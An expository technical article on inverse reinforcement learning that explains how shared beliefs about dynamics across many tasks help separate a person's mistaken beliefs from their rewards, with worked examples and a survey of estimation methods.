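# Assuming one shared dynamics belief across a person's many tasks in inverse reinforcement learning

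## Inferring what someone wants when they misunderstand how the world works

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what a person wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a machine to maximise a reward, a numerical score for how well things are going. The inverse problem starts with recorded behaviour and looks for a reward that would make that behaviour sensible. Engineers use it when a task is easier to demonstrate than to score. Economists have long studied nearly the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both traditions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of is a model of route preferences fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips.

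People act on their beliefs as well as their wants, and the two are easy to confuse. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a small craft between two flags. The players crashed often. Reddy and colleagues favour the explanation that the players wanted to land but underestimated gravity, because their button presses look closer to optimal in a slower version of the game than in the real one. A researcher who assumed that the players understood the game would instead have to conclude that they did not much mind crashing, or even liked it.

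*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. The dates alone are consistent with both explanations.

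### Rewards, beliefs and noisy choices

Researchers usually model such situations as a Markov decision process. At each step the person is in some state s (for the lander, its position, speed, tilt and landing site), picks an action a (one of six engine settings), and arrives in a next state s′. Four more quantities complete the description:

- The reward function r(s, a) is a numerical description of what the person wants in a task. With several tasks, r_k is the reward function of task k. A state-only reward depends on the state and not on the action.
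- The true dynamics P(s′ | s, a) are the real probabilities of the next state, given the current state and action.
- The believed dynamics B(s′ | s, a) are the probabilities the person plans with. They may differ from P.
- The discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, shrinks a reward for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 0.81 of its face value.

People do not pick the best action every time, so the usual model makes better actions likelier without making them certain. It has three equations:

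Q_k(s, a) = r_k(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ B(s′ | s, a) V_k(s′)

V_k(s) = log Σ_a exp Q_k(s, a)

π_k(a | s) = exp(Q_k(s, a) − V_k(s))

The first is the soft Bellman equation, which sets the long-run value Q of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of where the person expects to end up. The second defines the soft value function V_k, the long-run value of a state under the person's own reward and belief. It uses a "log-sum-exp", a smoothed maximum that is never below the largest Q and never exceeds it by more than the logarithm of the number of actions. The third is the soft-optimal policy, which gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its Q. If one action's Q is one unit higher than another's, the person is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it. None of these equations contains P. P determines where the craft goes, but of the two, only B affects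 which engine the player fires.

In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) proves that the soft Bellman equation has exactly one solution for any bounded reward and any transition probabilities, so a reward and a belief about the transitions together determine the policy. Kang also shows that two different accounts of the noise in a person's choices lead to the same equations, so data on states and actions cannot distinguish them. In the economists' account, every action carries a random bonus that the person sees but the researcher does not. In the machine-learning account, the person gets some extra reward for varying their choices.

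The difficulty lies in going backwards, from policy to reward. Watching someone's choices for long enough gives the researcher log-odds, the logarithm of how much likelier one action is than another in a given state. By the third equation, these equal differences in Q:

log [π_k(a | s) / π_k(a′ | s)] = Q_k(s, a) − Q_k(s, a′)

A simplified lander game with a single decision shows how a false belief can distort the inferred reward. The player can burn fuel or coast. The player's reward is 10 for landing, 0 for crashing and −1 for burning fuel, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Coasting actually ends in a crash 90% of the time, and burning 10% of the time. A player who knows this values coasting at 0.9 and burning at 7.1, and coasts about once in 500 decisions. A player who thinks coasting is as safe as burning values it at 8.1 and coasts 73% of the time.

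Suppose a researcher knows the fuel cost and the true odds, assumes that the player knows the odds too, and wants to infer x, the value the player places on landing. The log-odds of coasting are 1, and under the model they equal 1 − 0.72x. The researcher therefore infers that x = 0, meaning that the player does not care whether the craft lands or crashes. If the player thinks coasting is perfectly safe, the log-odds rise to 1.9 and the inferred x falls to −1.25, as if the player wanted to crash. More data would make the researcher more confident in the wrong value. This problem is called misspecification, a mismatch between the model of the person used in inference and the way the person really behaves.

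### What stays ambiguous even when the person is right

Standard methods avoid the problem by setting B equal to P. Economists call this rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust class it as a strong assumption. It is practical because the researcher can estimate P by counting what happens after each action, which leaves only the reward to infer.

Even so, behaviour in one environment does not identify the reward, where "identify" means that unlimited data of the given kind would pin it down uniquely. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove this with an explicit formula. Take any policy that gives every action some chance, and any function v of the state whatsoever. Then the reward

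r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

produces exactly that policy, with v as its soft value function. A count of free numbers agrees. With |S| states and |A| actions there are |S||A| rewards to find, while the choice probabilities supply only |S|(|A| − 1) independent values, because they sum to one in each state. That leaves |S| numbers free, one for each state.

Moving from one of these rewards to another is known as reward shaping. It gives the person a bonus for arriving in a state and subtracts the same amount, adjusted for discounting, when they leave. Formally, it adds γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s) to the reward, where h can be any function. This lowers every Q in state s by the same h(s), so the differences between actions stay the same, and so does the behaviour. The intuition, as Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) explain in *Identifiability and Generalizability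 from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is that raising the reward now and lowering it in the next period leaves the best long-run policy unchanged.

Shaping becomes a problem when someone uses the inferred reward elsewhere. For example, setting v to zero in the formula gives r = log π, which Rawat and Rust offer as a "trivial estimator". This reward fits the observed choices perfectly, but it implies that the lander player enjoys pressing particular buttons for their own sake. It therefore predicts the same presses under any gravity, so a researcher can't use it to learn what the player would do in a changed game. Knowing the reward of one action in every state would supply the |S| missing numbers, and econometricians often assume they know it. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is false, the fit stays perfect while the estimated rewards and the predictions for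 new conditions can both be wrong.

### Why one task cannot separate belief from reward

The problem gets much worse without the assumption that B equals P. The proof by Cao and colleagues doesn't require the real transition probabilities, so with any B in place of P, there is still a reward that fits the observed policy exactly. Whether the researcher supposes that the player believes in zero gravity or thinks the thrusters are swapped, some reward explains every button press, and shaping gives a family of others that do too. So if the reward can be anything, no amount of behaviour in one task can rule out any belief.

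Rawat and Rust make the same point by counting. The discount factor, the rewards and the beliefs add up to 1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A| unknown numbers, against |S|(|A| − 1) that the policy supplies. For a small problem with 10 states and 4 actions, that is 431 unknowns and 30 observed values. (They describe this as having "more equations than unknowns", which is the wrong way round. The count is also a little high, since the 40 sets of believed probabilities must each sum to one, but 391 unknowns are no more manageable.)

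Even when the reward in that one task is known, very different beliefs about the dynamics can explain the same behaviour. Reddy and colleagues point out that a belief in which every action leads to the best possible next state would explain whatever the player did, since no action would then count as a mistake. This is slightly too strong, because a soft-optimal player who believed that all actions led to the same state with the same reward would choose among them with equal probability, and real players favour some actions. But suppose the player is modelled as believing that the favourite action is certain to reach the best state and the others are slightly less likely to. Beliefs of this kind can match a wide range of choice frequencies without resembling anything the player thinks.

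Shah and colleagues cite a more general impossibility proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, in which the person's whole way of turning rewards into actions is unknown. Every reward is then compatible with every behaviour, because the person might act that way regardless of the reward. Inferring the reward therefore requires some assumption about the person that doesn't come from the data.

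### The shared-belief assumption

One candidate is to observe the same person in many tasks and assume that their reward r_k varies between tasks but their belief B about the dynamics stays the same. This shared-belief assumption amounts to giving Q, r and V the index k in the soft Bellman equation above, but not B.

The game Lunar Lander shows why assuming one shared dynamics belief across tasks might help. Reddy and colleagues treat the game's nine possible landing sites as nine tasks. A belief that every action carries the craft to the leftmost site could explain anything a player does when that site is the goal, but it doesn't explain the same player's actions when the goal is on the far right.

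Reddy and colleagues also assume that the belief does not change over time, which they consider reasonable for someone who has practised with a machine and still finds it hard to control. Their training tasks are anchor tasks, in which the researcher already knows the person's reward. They estimate the belief from these tasks and then use it to infer what the person wants in other tasks. In principle their method can work without known rewards, but they found that this usually made the correct belief too hard to learn.

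Shah and colleagues make a broader assumption, that the demonstrator "plans in the same way for sufficiently similar environments". This covers the person's entire planning procedure, so impatience and short-sightedness carry over between tasks along with false beliefs. They call the assumption strong, since people may have rules of thumb for particular kinds of task. They also show that it is not enough by itself, because someone who maximises a reward in every task behaves exactly like someone who minimises the opposite reward in every task. To rule out the second person, they also assume either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that some of the tasks are anchor tasks.

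The soft-optimal model already excludes that second person, because everyone in it pursues their own reward. But a similar problem remains. A player who wants to go left and thinks the controls work normally can press the same buttons, across many tasks, as one who wants to go right and thinks they are reversed.

Econometricians have reached the same idea by a different route. *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations* (An, Hu and Xiao, 2018) starts from economist Charles Manski's observation that the same choices can fit many combinations of preferences and expectations. It assumes that a person's beliefs about how the state changes stay constant over time, which rules out learning. In one application, women decide whether to take paid work, and the belief is about how that decision will affect household income. The reward also stays constant, but the time left before a final period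 varies. A person with many periods left has a different future to plan for than the same person near the end, and so chooses differently even in the same state. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey, explains that when payoffs and transition probabilities are constant, all change in the choice probabilities over time must come from the approach of the final period. When there is no final period, An and colleagues need another variable whose dynamics the researcher knows.

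How much a shared belief helps depends on what else the researcher knows. A new task adds |S|(|A| − 1) log-odds, but if its reward is unknown and unrestricted, it also adds |S||A| unknowns. The researcher has to make up the difference with anchor tasks, a restriction such as state-only rewards, or a reference action. A reference action is one, such as staying put, whose believed consequences the researcher takes as known.

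### The mirror-image design: one reward, several environments

Related research keeps the reward fixed and varies the dynamics. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh proposed an early version in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The learner chooses a sequence of environments, observes the same person acting optimally in each, and looks for a reward consistent with all of them.

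The mechanism is easiest to follow with two environments, as in the work of Cao and colleagues. Call the dynamics P₁ and P₂, the observed policies π₁ and π₂, and the unknown soft value functions v₁ and v₂. The shaping formula gives one expression for the reward from each environment. The reward is the same in both, so the two expressions must be equal:

log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ Σ_s′ P₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) = log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ Σ_s′ P₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′)

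This holds for every state and action, which gives |S||A| linear equations in 2|S| unknown values. If the actions have sufficiently different effects in the two environments, the equations determine the reward up to an added constant, which never affects behaviour. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward can be determined this way if and only if the matrix of coefficients has rank 2|S| − 1, which a researcher can check. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 equations and 20 unknowns, and the rank must be 19.

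No number of environments is enough to infer everything a person wants when some states include a variable that the person cannot influence, such as the weather or the stock market. A farmer may love sunny days for their own sake, but nothing the farmer does brings the sun out, so the farmer's choices never show this preference.

The latest work on this design addresses which environments to collect demonstrations in. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first cycle through the available dynamics to roughly estimate the reward, then request demonstrations where they would add the most information. In their experiments, this produced equally transferable rewards with as few as a fifth of the demonstrations that the comparison methods needed.

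All of this deals with shaping but not with false beliefs, because P₁ and P₂ belong in the equation only if the person plans with them. Suppose a player has the same mistaken idea of gravity in two versions of the game and so behaves identically in both. The two log π terms cancel. If the environments pass the rank test, at least one of the value functions must then be constant, and the inferred reward is log π plus a constant. This is the button-presser's reward again, but now it appears to be the only possible answer. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantees to people who act suboptimally, but with an extra error proportional to the suboptimality, and a badly wrong belief can make that error large.

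The two designs also differ in how hard the equations are to solve. With one reward and several known environments, the unknown values are multiplied by probabilities the researcher has measured, so linear algebra is enough. Under the shared-belief assumption, the unknown B multiplies the values V_k, which also depend on B, so the problem is not linear unless more is known.

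## Fitting one belief to behaviour in many tasks

Under the shared-belief assumption, the researcher looks for one belief B, plus one reward function per task, that together make the recorded actions as likely as possible. Let D_k be the state-action pairs recorded in task k. The researcher then chooses B and the rewards r_1, r_2 and so on to maximise

Σ_k Σ_(s,a) in D_k log π_k(a | s)

subject to the soft Bellman equation, which must hold for every task, state and action with the same B. With a single task and with P in place of B, this is what *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes as a standard approach.

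This objective doesn't use the recorded next states, so the only evidence about B is which actions the player chose. The probability of a whole recording does include a factor P(s′ | s, a) for each step, but that factor doesn't depend on B or the rewards. Ordinary methods for learning dynamics, which predict the next state from the state and action, would recover P here rather than B because, as Reddy and colleagues point out, the outcome the player expected may never have happened.

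B is also the only unknown that appears in more than one task's equations. If B were fixed, the problem would split into a separate problem for each task. Recordings of a player heading for the left landing site can therefore improve the estimate of what the player wants in other tasks only by improving the estimate of B.

### How different tasks change the estimate of B

Estimation programs usually start from a guess and improve it in small steps along the gradient, the direction in which the likelihood rises fastest. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, derive this gradient for one task. If φ is a parameter of the belief, its effect on an action's value is

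∂Q_k(s, a)/∂φ = γ Σ_s′ [∂B(s′ | s, a)/∂φ] V_k(s′) + γ Σ_s′ B(s′ | s, a) Σ_a′ π_k(a′ | s′) ∂Q_k(s′, a′)/∂φ

The first term is the direct effect of B on an action's value, which rises when B shifts probability towards states the person values. The second term adds the effect of changes in the values of later states. The gradient of log π_k(a | s) is the effect on the chosen action's Q minus the probability-weighted average effect over all actions. With several tasks, the program adds up their gradients.

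Suppose a lander player can fire a side engine or wait. The player believes that firing takes the craft to the left pad with probability b and otherwise to the right pad. In task 1 the left pad is worth 4 and the right pad 0, and in task 2 the values are the other way round. Waiting has a long-run value of 1.8 in both tasks, and γ is 0.9. The log-odds of firing are then 3.6b − 1.8 in task 1 and 1.8 − 3.6b in task 2. Each task's gradient with respect to b is the product of four factors: the number of recorded decisions, the observed share of firing minus the predicted share, γ, and the value of the left pad minus the value of the right.

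Fitting starts at b = 0.5, which predicts that the player fires half the time in both tasks. If the player fires 67% of the time in task 1 and 33% in task 2, the gradients from both tasks raise b, and b = 0.7 fits both.

Now suppose the player fires 67% of the time in both tasks. The data from task 1 raise b, since a player who wants the left pad and fires often presumably expects to go left, and the data from task 2 lower it for the opposite reason. With equal data from each task, b stays at 0.5, and the model predicts too little firing in both. With three times as much data from task 1, b settles at 0.60, which still doesn't fit the behaviour in either task.

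If the rewards are known, this misfit remains, and the researcher can see that something in the model is wrong. But a program that also estimates the rewards can remove the misfit by adding about 0.7 to the reward for firing in both tasks, as though the player enjoyed using the engine. With different additions, it could fit the behaviour perfectly at any other value of b.

The formula also gives a task more influence on b when it has many recorded decisions or a large difference in value between the possible outcomes. If the two pads were worth the same, the task would have no influence.

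### Inverse soft Q-learning

A program can handle the Bellman equations in two ways. Rawat and Rust describe the nested fixed point method, which solves the equations exactly for every trial set of parameters before computing the likelihood. With a shared belief, every change to B means solving them again for every task. The other method treats the Q-values as unknowns too, and they only have to satisfy the equations at the end. Its proponents in economics reported that it was much faster, but Rawat and Rust attribute this to the slow equation solver used for the nested method in the comparison. They say the two methods take roughly the same time when the nested method uses a better solver.

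Reddy and colleagues take the alternative approach in their algorithm, inverse soft Q-learning. They designed it for several anchor tasks. Each task has its own approximation of Q_k, which may be a table, a linear model or a small neural network, while all tasks share one model of B. The soft Bellman error measures how far a task's Q-values are from agreeing with B:

δ_k(s, a) = Q_k(s, a) − Σ_s′ B(s′ | s, a) [r_k(s, a, s′) + γ V_k(s′)]

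The reward may depend on the next state, so the player plans with the reward they expect, which may differ from the one they get. The constrained problem is to maximise the likelihood of the actions subject to δ_k(s, a) = 0 for every task k, state s and action a.

Exact constraints are hard to enforce with neural networks, so the algorithm instead minimises a cost that penalises violations:

−Σ_k Σ_(s,a) in D_k log π_k(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ_k Σ_s,a δ_k(s, a)²

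The first term makes the Q-values match the player's actions. The second, the only term containing B, makes those Q-values consistent with B and the known rewards. If the penalty weight ρ were zero, the Q-values could fit the actions perfectly and B could be anything. When no single B suits two tasks, errors remain in one or both tasks.

Reddy and colleagues set ρ to 0.002 in a grid world and in Lunar Lander, and to 2 in a navigation task with continuous positions. Any finite ρ allows some Bellman error, and small errors can add up over a long plan. Rawat and Rust give an upper bound on the error in the value function: the largest Bellman error divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, a Bellman error of 0.1 allows values to be off by up to 10. Uneven errors in the values can distort B, but an equal shift in every value would be harmless because it changes neither the choices nor the comparison between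 believed outcomes.

Economists have a very similar method, which Rawat and Rust call a penalised likelihood estimator. It subtracts a multiple of the mean squared Bellman error from the log-likelihood. Its main purpose is to make large state spaces manageable, not to account for false beliefs.

Continuous states cause two further difficulties. The first is that the program can't check the Bellman error in infinitely many states. Reddy and colleagues use constraint sampling, which runs a random policy in the real environment and penalises errors only at the state-action pairs it visits. They used 500 such runs for the navigation task and 100 for Lunar Lander. A possible weakness is that these states come from P. A player who imagines weak gravity may plan around states that the real game rarely produces, and the sampled constraints do little to keep the Q-values consistent with B in those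 states.

The other difficulty is averaging over infinitely many next states. For the navigation task, Reddy and colleagues assume that B is deterministic, so each action has one expected outcome and the average becomes a single term. Under this assumption, the model cannot represent a player who is unsure what a button does.

The physics in Lunar Lander comes from a program with seven adjustable settings, such as engine power and game speed, and has no usable formula. Reddy and colleagues drew 100 random combinations of settings and represented B as 100 weights, one for each resulting version of the game. They found that game speed mattered far more than the other six settings, and reported a search over speed alone. The published belief for this game is therefore close to a single number, shared by nine tasks. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs with many more parameters would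 need better ways of limiting the possible answers.

### The action-intent prior

One way to limit the answers is to assume that the player is wrong about which action does what, but right about which outcomes are possible. Reddy and colleagues call this the action-intent prior. It defines the belief as

B(s′ | s, a) = Σ_c P(s′ | s, c) f(c | s, a)

where f(c | s, a) is the probability that a player who takes action a in state s intends the effect that action c really has. If the left button actually moves a player down, and the player thinks it moves them left, then f gives probability 1 to the action that really moves left. The program estimates f and computes B from it, so the researcher must already know P.

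The grid world used by Reddy and colleagues has 49 states and 4 actions, so an unrestricted belief has 49 × 4 × 48 = 9,408 free probabilities. The action-intent prior reduces these to 49 × 4 × 3 = 588, or to 4 × 3 = 12 if the player mixes up the buttons in the same way everywhere.

Reddy and colleagues describe the prior as encouraging B to resemble P, but it does not penalise distance from P. A player who confuses every button fits the prior as well as one who confuses none. The prior excludes any outcome that no available action can produce, so it is a poor fit for mistakes about gravity. If the craft falls fast whichever engine is on, no mixture of real actions describes a player who expects it to drift down slowly.

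### Known rewards first, or everything at once

Once the researcher can fit B, they can infer the unknown rewards in two ways. Reddy and colleagues use a two-stage method, which fits B on anchor tasks, freezes it, and then runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on the other tasks with B in place of P. Each of those other tasks is then a separate problem, and any standard method will work.

Anchor tasks are easy to find when the rules of an activity define success. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study of professional tennis servers by Anderson and colleagues, who assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the server's belief, they can then estimate how the server thinks serve direction affects the chance of winning. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) mentions other examples, including work that estimates drivers'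 skill given that they don't want to hit obstacles.

In the two-stage route, mistakes in B pass into every later reward, and the later tasks can't correct them. The route also assumes that the belief doesn't change over time. If someone learns the controls during the anchor tasks, the frozen B will be out of date when the researcher uses it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that several other methods for modelling human error likewise treat the person's policy as fixed.

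The joint route fits B and all the unknown rewards together, so every task can in principle inform the belief. Reddy and colleagues usually found this too difficult. Changes in the rewards can often cancel a change in B, as in the example of the player who fires too often.

For the same reason, the joint route gains nothing when the rewards are unrestricted, because the unknown tasks then fit equally well whatever B is. If the data include anchor tasks, only those tasks determine B, so the joint and two-stage routes give the same answer. The unknown tasks can help only if the researcher restricts their rewards or adds prior information about the rewards or the belief.

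### Joint estimators built for one reward

Herman and colleagues published an early joint estimator called simultaneous estimation of rewards and dynamics (SERD). It has separate parameters for the reward, the person's belief and the true dynamics, and maximises the probability of the whole recording, including the next states. Each round solves the soft Bellman equation, computes the gradient given above and updates all the parameters. SERD handles one reward function and was not built for several tasks.

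They designed SERD to learn from fewer demonstrations and tested it on a simulated traveller crossing a map of forest and open ground. A step goes in the intended direction 80% of the time in the open but only 30% in the forest. A traveller who avoids the forest provides few examples of what happens there, but avoiding it suggests that walking there is unreliable.

This inference works only because Herman and colleagues set the belief B equal to the true dynamics P in their experiments. If B and P have separate, unlinked parameters, the traveller's choices carry no information about P, and the observed transitions carry none about B. If a researcher sets them equal when the traveller is mistaken, that mistake biases the estimate of P.

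Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace this all-or-nothing choice with an adjustable one. Their objective is the average over the data of

log π(a | s) + λ log B(s′ | s, a)

where the weight λ expresses how accurate the researcher expects the person's belief to be. With λ = 0 the belief is free. With λ = 1 the objective matches the one in Herman and colleagues' experiments. As λ grows, B approaches the observed transition frequencies wherever there are data.

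In task 1 of the lander example, suppose the rewards are known, the player fires 67% of the time, and the engine actually takes the craft left half the time. With plenty of data, the estimate of b is 0.70 for λ = 0, 0.60 for λ = 1 and 0.52 for λ = 10. The behaviour is the same each time, so the researcher's choice of λ largely determines how mistaken the player appears to be.

Wei and colleagues note that without such a term, the method cannot tell a high reward from a falsely optimistic belief, and they say the term helps "to some extent". The term applies only to actions the person took. For other actions, the algorithm tends to make B pessimistic, because expecting bad outcomes from them makes the person's choices look sensible. This is useful for training simulated robots to avoid unfamiliar situations, which is their purpose. It is a drawback for studying human beliefs, since people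 may avoid an action for other reasons. The method assumes a single reward function, but a researcher could sum its objective over tasks with one shared B.

Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, study animals that see the world only through noisy senses. They use one set of parameters to describe the animal's reward and its internal model, including its beliefs about its own senses. Before looking at any behaviour, they train a neural network to act well for every setting of these parameters. They then search for the setting that best explains the recorded actions, averaging over what the animal might have sensed. Training in advance means they don't have to solve a new planning problem for each candidate belief, which would also save time with many tasks. But they fit one set of parameters to one animal,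 and don't combine a separate reward for each task with a shared belief.

### Methods built for many tasks

Other methods were designed for many tasks, but assume that the tasks share something other than a false belief. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the rewards in different tasks come from a common, unknown distribution. Their simplest algorithm draws a reward and a level of randomness for each task, computes the resulting policies, and weights the whole set of draws by how well those policies predict all the demonstrations. Data from the other tasks can then improve the estimates for tasks with little data.

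They also offer a version that starts from a prior on how far the person's policy falls short of the best one, without specifying how people choose between better and worse actions. In both versions, the researcher either knows the dynamics or is uncertain about them, and the person has no separate, possibly false, belief about them. Drawing one belief B for all tasks, alongside the separate rewards, would turn the method into a fully Bayesian version of the joint route. Drawing a slightly different B for each task would relax the shared-belief assumption.

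*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to large groups of people, such as the users of an online platform. The method treats each person as a task with its own reward. It assumes that everyone's log-odds are mixtures of a few common patterns, so one person's data can fill gaps in another's.

This also saves computation. Once the dynamics are fixed and some weighted average of the rewards in each state is known, the reward is a linear function of the logarithms of the choice probabilities, plus a constant. The program can then, with a small approximation, do the slow part once per pattern instead of once per person. With 128 tasks, it ran up to 13 times as fast as a method that fitted each task separately.

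Tran and colleagues use the observed transitions, so in effect they assume that everyone's belief is correct. The same calculation would work with any other fixed B, but only if different people shared the same mistake, which is a stronger assumption than one person keeping the same belief in several tasks.

Shah and colleagues' method, also built for many tasks, is the most flexible of these. It replaces the soft Bellman equation with a value iteration network, a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. The network repeats an approximate planning step whose details it can learn from data. All tasks share the same network weights, and each has its own reward.

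Their two algorithms follow the two routes. With anchor tasks, they train the network to reproduce the person's behaviour given the known rewards. They then freeze the network and adjust the reward in each remaining task until the network's output matches what the person did.

Without anchor tasks, the joint algorithm first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner and uses it to make an initial guess at the rewards. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together. Without the initial training, joint training from a random start hardly recovers the rewards at all. With it, the joint algorithm did about as well in simulations as the one with anchor tasks. This is more encouraging than Reddy and colleagues' experience with unknown rewards, but most of the simulated people were close enough to optimal for the starting point to be a good guess, and the rewards depended only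 on the state.

This flexibility makes the result harder to interpret. The part of the network that represents transitions could encode a mistaken belief about movement, but other weights could produce the same behaviour, and so could the player's impatience or short-sightedness. This may not matter to a researcher who only wants the rewards, but finding out what the player believes about gravity requires a method that estimates B explicitly.

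## What many tasks reveal when their rewards are known

Suppose a researcher knows the person's reward in every task, can set as many tasks as they like, and watches long enough to learn every choice probability exactly. Even then, the choices reveal only how the person thinks the actions differ. The researcher needs some other way to learn what the person expects from at least one of them. Real studies have less information than this, so they can recover the hidden part of the belief only by assuming something about the belief itself.

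### Reducing the belief to what affects behaviour

Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, studied the reverse problem of inferring rewards when the beliefs are known. They prove that choices determine the rewards only once the researcher has fixed the discount factor, the distribution of the noise, and the person's present and future preferences for one reference alternative. Kang turns their argument into a linear equation for the soft value function. The derivation below, which is a few lines of algebra and not a published theorem, starts from that equation but treats the rewards as known and B as unknown.

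Pick any action and call it action 0. Let B_a be the matrix of believed transition probabilities under action a, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. By the definition of the soft-optimal policy, V_k(s) = Q_k(s, 0) − log π_k(0 | s). Replacing Q_k(s, 0) with the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation gives

V_k(s) = r_k(s, 0) + γ Σ_s′ B_0(s′ | s) V_k(s′) − log π_k(0 | s)

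The researcher knows the first term and observes the last. Call their combination a_k(s) = r_k(s, 0) − log π_k(0 | s), where the subscript k marks a task and a_k is a list of numbers, not an action. With I for the identity matrix, the equation becomes

(I − γB_0) V_k = a_k

The matrix on the left always has an inverse because γ is less than 1. So a researcher who knew B_0 could calculate every long-run value directly from how often the person takes action 0.

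The log-odds of action a against action 0 equal the difference in their Q-values, which is the known reward difference plus γ(B_a − B_0)V_k. Let d_k,a be the log-odds minus the reward difference. Substituting for V_k gives

d_k,a = G_a a_k, where G_a = γ(B_a − B_0)(I − γB_0)^(−1)

Both d_k,a and a_k come from rewards and choice frequencies, so G_a is the only unknown. Its entry for states s and s′ is the extra discounted time the person expects to spend in s′ if they take action a once in s and action 0 forever after, compared with taking action 0 all along. Extra time in one state means less time in others, so each row of G_a adds up to zero. Similarly, for rewards, Magnac and Thesmar find that choices reveal the difference in value between two plans that differ in their first action and then return to the reference alternative, even without the future preferences for that alternative.

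Two beliefs B and B′ with the same G matrices produce the same behaviour in every task. Let π_k be the policy that B produces in task k, and let V′ = (I − γB′_0)^(−1) a_k. Under B′, the value of action a in state s is then V′(s) + log π_k(a | s). The exponentials of these values sum over actions to exp V′(s), as the definition of the soft value function requires, so V′ solves the soft Bellman equation under B′. That equation has only one solution, so B′ also produces π_k.

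Conversely, if two beliefs have different G matrices, some list a_k gives different results when multiplied by each. The researcher can choose a task's rewards to produce this list, and two people who hold these beliefs will then behave differently in that task. Unlimited tasks therefore identify G but nothing about B beyond G.

Rearranging the definition of G_a shows what is missing:

B_a = B_0 + (1/γ) G_a (I − γB_0)

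Once the researcher knows B_0, they can work out the believed effects of every other action. But any guess at B_0 gives a B_a whose rows add up to one, and the guess fits all the data as long as none of the resulting probabilities is negative. In Reddy and colleagues' grid world, the G matrices supply 7,056 of the 9,408 numbers in an unrestricted belief. The missing 2,352 are as many as it takes to describe one action.

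Reddy and colleagues recommend more training tasks as one remedy when several beliefs explain the demonstrations equally well. More tasks help until they have determined G, after which further tasks add nothing.

### Two people who always behave alike

Ana and Ben each move between two rooms using the actions "wait" and "go", and both have a discount factor of 0.9. Ana believes that waiting keeps her where she is and that going switches rooms 5% of the time. Ben believes that waiting puts him in either room with equal probability and that going always switches rooms.

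Take "wait" as action 0. If Ana goes once from room 1 and then waits forever, she has a 5% chance of spending all her future time in room 2, which is worth 0.9 + 0.9² + ... = 9 discounted steps. Her expected gain is 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 steps. If Ben goes once, he is certain to be in room 2 at the next step, instead of having an even chance, and after that the coin flips erase any difference. He gains 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 steps. The same reasoning applies in room 2, so both people have

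G = [−0.45, 0.45; 0.45, −0.45]

Now suppose Ana and Ben have a task with a reward of 1 for each step in room 2 and 0 for each step in room 1. Let x be the log-odds of choosing "go" in room 1. By symmetry, the log-odds in room 2 are −x. The entry of a_k for room 2 exceeds the entry for room 1 by 1 − x, so x = 0.45(1 − x), which gives x = 0.31. Ana and Ben both choose "go" 58% of the time in room 1 and 42% of the time in room 2. If each "go" also lowers the reward by 0.5, both people's log-odds fall to −0.16 in room 1 and −0.84 in room 2. By the proof above, their choice probabilities match in every other task too.

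Ana and Ben make the same choices for different reasons. In the task without the cost, Ana thinks being in room 2 is worth 6.9 more than being in room 1, because she expects to stay wherever she is for a long time. Ben thinks the difference is worth only 0.69, because the next coin flip may move him anyway. But Ben trusts the button completely, while Ana thinks it hardly works. She expects it to have a tenth of the effect he does, which offsets the tenfold difference in how much they value being in room 2.

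Many other beliefs fit as well. Suppose someone believes that waiting switches rooms with probability w, and going with probability g, in either room. They will behave like Ana and Ben whenever

g = 0.05 + 1.9w

Ana is at one end of this line, with w = 0, and Ben is at the other, with w = 0.5. Someone in between might think that waiting switches rooms 20% of the time and going switches them 43% of the time. The line stops at Ben because g cannot exceed 1. Sometimes this limit on probabilities leaves only one possible belief. If a person acted as though one "go" gave them the full 9 extra steps in the other room, they would have to believe that waiting never switches rooms and going always does. For weaker effects, the limit leaves a range of possible beliefs.

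A researcher who only wants to infer rewards in further tasks can use either Ana's belief or Ben's and get the same answer, because G also determines which rewards fit a given policy. But the choice of belief matters for predicting the effect of new information. If both people learn that "go" always works, Ana will go 71% of the time in room 1, while Ben, who already thought so, will stay at 58%.

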